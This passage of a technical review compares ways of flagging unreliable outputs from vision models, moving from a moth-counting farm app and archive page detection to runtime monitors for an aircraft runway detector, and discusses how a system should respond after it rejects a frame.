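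Dalmia and colleagues dealt with the second case by adding a small classifier that shares its first layers with the detector. They trained it to separate photographs of trap catch from other pictures, including COCO images, leaves and whole traps. If it classifies a photograph as not showing trap catch, the app prompts the user to take another one.

Retaking a photograph takes little effort if the app asks for it immediately. In a trial with 17 phones, the app had to upload each picture for analysis, so some farmers took a photograph in the field, walked to a place with a signal, learned that the picture was invalid, and had to walk back. Dalmia and colleagues therefore compressed the model from about 132 to 5 megabytes so that it could run on the phone. This raised the average counting error from 0.91 to 1.02 moths per photograph, which is a minor drawback compared with a second walk to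 the field.

Under the median rule of 2022, the farmer instead gets no advice, and the developers keep the photograph for the dataset. This helps them with the next version of the detector, for which they need examples of what the current one handles badly, but the farmer still has to decide about spraying.

### Passing doubtful photographs to a larger model

Agrawal, Papanai and White (2024) replaced the refusal with three stages in *Maintaining User Trust Through Multistage Uncertainty Aware Inference*. A small model on the phone analyses the photograph first. If it abstains, the app sends the photograph to a larger model on a server, and if that model abstains too, a human expert counts the moths.

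They also changed the rule for abstaining. Each model counts its boxes twice, once above a lower confidence level and once above an upper one, and abstains only if the two counts lead to different advice. The advice is no action for no moths, caution for one to seven, and spraying for eight or more.

A photograph might have five boxes scored 0.90 and four scored 0.35. The median score is 0.90, so the median rule accepts the photograph and the model reports nine moths, enough to recommend spraying. The newer rule counts the boxes that score above 0.3 and above 0.6, which gives nine and five. These counts lead to different advice, so the model abstains. With eleven boxes at 0.90 and ten at 0.35, the counts are 21 and 11. The number of moths is very uncertain, but both counts are high enough to recommend spraying, so the model answers.

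This rule fits the purpose better because it ignores uncertainty that cannot change the decision. However, it can still accept an irrelevant photograph. If the detector draws no boxes on a picture of a wall, both counts are zero and the app would recommend no action, so the separate check for trap catch is still useful.

The chain adds delay. In one deployment, the phone returned a result in well under a second, while an answer from the server took about seven hours on average, largely because of patchy connections. In small trials, users were willing to wait up to 24 hours.

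Agrawal and colleagues tested the chain on 2,093 photographs for false alarms, where the app wrongly recommends spraying. For the same share of photographs left unanswered, the chain had fewer false alarms than the phone model alone, especially when that share was below 20%. In some cases it even beat the server model. The overall accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the researchers assume that the human expert is always right, so sending more photographs to the expert can only improve the result.

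### Predicting the accuracy of page detection

Archives that digitise old books need to find the borders of each page in a scan before other software can find and read the lines of text. *Confidence Estimation for Object Detection in Document Images* (Boillet, Kermorvant and Paquet, 2022) compares ways to identify the images on which a page detector has failed. The detector was trained on one collection of handwritten documents. Its average precision was 94% on that collection, but only about 60% on 300 images from medieval books of hours (prayer books).

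Two of these use dropout sampling, with ten passes per image. The first treats the result of one pass as correct, computes the average precision of another pass against it, and averages this over all pairs of passes. The second is the variance of the number of pages found, which is 0 if every pass finds one page and 16 if half the passes find one page and the other half find one page and eight fragments.

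The learned alternative predicts an image's average precision from a single ordinary pass. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, makes the prediction from eight kinds of measurement of the detected shapes, such as their height and width relative to the image, how well they fill their bounding rectangles, and the distances between their centres. Boillet and colleagues trained it on the same documents as the detector, where they could compute each image's actual average precision.

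They then removed the least certain images step by step and measured the average precision on the rest. For a given share of rejections, the learned predictor raised average precision the most. Dropout sampling did only slightly better than averaging the detector's own probabilities, although it needed ten times as many passes. Using 25 or 50 passes gave no improvement over ten.

The likely reason is that correct results have a predictable form. A scan shows one or two large, roughly rectangular pages, so a page surrounded by small fragments is probably a mistake, whatever the book looks like. This would also explain why a predictor trained on one collection worked on another. The predictor could still fail if the detector drew one neat rectangle around the wrong thing, such as the table under the book.

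In an archive, a rejected image can wait until a person reviews it. Boillet and colleagues had annotators draw the correct borders on the images with the lowest confidence, then trained the detector further on them. With 120 images chosen by the learned predictor, average precision on the books of hours rose to 87.4%, close to the 86.2% reached with 300 images chosen at random. With 129 images chosen by comparing dropout passes, it reached 91.4%. Boillet and colleagues still prefer the learned predictor, which was ahead for most of the process. But the best score for rejecting images is evidently not always the best for choosing which images to annotate.

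The measure of accuracy also has to match the purpose. In a repeat of the annotation experiment with lines of handwriting, the learned predictor led to better average precision than dropout sampling (44.4% against 36.2%), but a text-recognition program got fewer characters wrong with the lines from dropout sampling (20.4% against 22.5%). The learned predictor had favoured lines that matched the annotators' outlines, including every tall or hanging stroke, and that match mattered less for reading the words.

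### Three kinds of monitor for a runway detector

A vision-based landing system finds the runway in a camera image and computes the aircraft's position from it, so a wrong bounding box can produce a wrong position. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors that reject images or detections while the system is running.

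The first monitor checks that the system is operating within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. It uses position and attitude data to check that the aircraft is inside a defined approach path. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll by more than 10 degrees.

The OOD monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.

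The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor is meant to detect when the detector is wrong. It compares values from just before the detector's output with those of correct detections in training. Dario and colleagues group the values from correct detections into clusters and draw the smallest box around each cluster. The monitor rejects a new detection if its values fall outside all the boxes.

Under this scheme, a monitor that uses the detector's features or confidence scores is an OMS monitor, even if its inventors built it to find unfamiliar objects. VOS and mean top-3 uncertainty would both be OMS monitors.

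Dario and colleagues trained a small YOLOv5 detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted the detector as failing on an image if it missed the runway or drew a false box, and required an overlap of 0.7 instead of the usual 0.5. By this standard, the detector failed on 20.2% of the images.

The evaluation measures three shares of all test images: those the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects (safety gain), those the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts (residual hazard), and those the detector gets right but the monitor rejects (availability cost). With all three monitors together, out of every 1,000 images, the system rejects 97 that the detector gets wrong and 311 that it gets right, and accepts 105 that it gets wrong and 487 that it gets right.

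Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch about half of the errors. But the system also rejects 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would catch 41% of the errors. The following table, calculated from their results, compares each combination with random rejection, in per cent.

| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
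|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 21 | 23 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 19 | 20 | 19.9 |
| OMS | 11 | 20 | 18.1 |
| ODD and OOD | 35 | 37 | 19.5 |
| ODD and OMS | 28 | 37 | 17.6 |
| OOD and OMS | 27 | 35 | 18.0 |
| All three | 41 | 48 | 17.7 |

On these ordinary images, the ODD and OOD monitors do barely better than chance. The detector was right on 78% of the images the ODD monitor rejected, almost the same as its 80% on the whole test set. The OMS monitor catches nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two raises the share of rejected images from 28% to 41% without making the detector more reliable on the accepted images.

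A second experiment used copies of the test images, artificially degraded at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor cannot detect the degradation, because the aircraft's position is unchanged. The table shows some of the results for the other two monitors, again in per cent.

| Degradation | Wrong without a monitor | OOD: images rejected | OOD: errors caught | OMS: images rejected | OMS: errors caught |
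|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, small | 32 | 99.8 | 100 | 15 | 12 |
| Gaussian noise, large | 82 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 6 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 22 |
| Fog, large | 29 | 95 | 96 | 17 | 27 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 16 |

The OOD monitor catches every error under noise because it rejects practically every noisy image, including the 68% that the detector still handles correctly at the lowest noise level. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. The monitor accepts most images with frosted blur, even though this blur nearly doubles the error rate.

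Under noise, the OMS monitor does worse than random rejection. One likely reason is that it checks the values behind each detected box, so if noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box, the monitor has nothing to check. On a landing approach, an empty list of detections could serve as an alarm, because every image inside the design domain should show a runway.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

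Researchers disagree about whether monitors should look for unfamiliar inputs at all. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that monitors are meant to stop wrong answers, and that familiarity is a poor substitute for correctness because a network can be right on unfamiliar images and wrong on familiar ones. They also object that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. As they progressively brightened the pictures in a standard test, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious point at which the pictures became unfamiliar.

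Their main experiment simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. It covered two image classifiers and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed only new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors, because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered images of known classes, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

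The 7% comes from test sets with a large share of unfamiliar images, and the problem could be much worse in ordinary use. One of the tested classifiers got 6.3% of familiar images wrong. If one image in 1,000 showed a new class, 100,000 images would include 100 from new classes and about 6,300 familiar images that the classifier got wrong. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100, which is less than 2% of all errors.

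The results on ordinary runway images support Guérin and colleagues. The detector was barely more likely to be wrong on images from outside the approach path or with unusual brightness, and the monitor based on the detector's behaviour removed more errors per rejection.

The result reverses on degraded images. Under heavy noise, the OMS monitor, which was fitted to correct detections on clean images, missed 94% of the errors, while the cruder OOD monitor caught them all. An engineer who had compared the two only on ordinary images would have chosen the OMS monitor.

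The main reply to Guérin and colleagues is that nobody has error labels for unforeseen conditions. Developers can label a detector's mistakes in fog if they have photographs of fog, but not its mistakes under a sensor fault they haven't thought of. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), a study with several of the same authors, measured how much this matters for setting a monitor's threshold. It tested 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats, including new classes, blur and adversarial attacks (small changes meant to fool the network).

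The best thresholds came from tuning on familiar images together with examples of the same threat used in the test, but Dang and colleagues call such prior knowledge impractical for safety-critical systems. Tuning on the eight other threats worked less well than using familiar images alone and balancing the share of errors caught against the share of correct answers accepted. The mixture of threats spread the scores so widely that the resulting threshold suited none of them well. This is a reason for caution about stand-ins such as the blacked-out photographs used by Oksuz and colleagues, although those did improve on a rule that accepts 95% of familiar images.

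The reply does not refute the original argument, because the two concern different stages. Guérin and colleagues want to evaluate monitors by the errors they catch, which requires labels only for the test images. They fit their own monitors without examples of unsafe inputs. By their standard, the OOD monitor is the better one under noise. The lack of labels is a serious problem for anyone who trains a monitor on errors. It also limits the evaluation, since a test can include only the conditions that somebody thought of.

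Boillet and colleagues' page predictor shows that training on errors can sometimes carry over to new material, but it had the advantage that wrong results look similar in every book. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a network on a person detector's failures, and it helped much less in bad weather than on ordinary photographs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a landing network's position estimate when the internal features on which the network relies are missing for a new image, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. Engineers must first identify those features, but they need neither a definition of unfamiliar images nor examples of errors. The network can still go wrong when the features are present, for instance if they respond to a road that looks like a runway.

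There is a good case for using both kinds of monitor on an aircraft and counting the errors that each one catches. Error counts do not capture the full value of the ODD monitor, because its rules are also simple enough for engineers to verify and it keeps the system out of conditions it was not designed for.

### After a rejected frame

Dario and colleagues treat each image separately and don't specify what the aircraft does after a rejection. They conclude that the method rejects too many correct images for use in a safety-critical system. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that most studies of monitors stop at raising an alarm. They list possible responses, including switching to a simpler controller, using a backup sensor, cleaning up the image and handing control to a person. They also warn that a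 handover can be dangerous when a fast reaction is needed.

How to respond depends partly on which monitor raised the alarm. If the OOD monitor reports noise, another camera may still provide a clear image. If the ODD monitor reports that the aircraft is outside its approach path, a clearer image will not help, because the problem is the aircraft's position.

The ODD monitor also needs the aircraft's position and attitude from a source other than the camera, and Dario and colleagues assume that satellite navigation and motion sensors supply them. The aircraft can fall back on the same sensors when the vision system rejects a frame. If they fail, the aircraft loses both the fallback and the monitor when it depends most on the camera.

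How long the system can wait depends on the distance to the runway. An airliner approaching at 140 knots covers three nautical miles in about 77 seconds, so early in the approach the system can skip a few frames or alert the pilots, who can break off the landing. At 0.08 nautical miles, the near end of the approach path, about two seconds remain. Unlike a cotton farmer, who can wait seven hours for a second opinion, a landing system therefore needs its fallback running before the first rejection.
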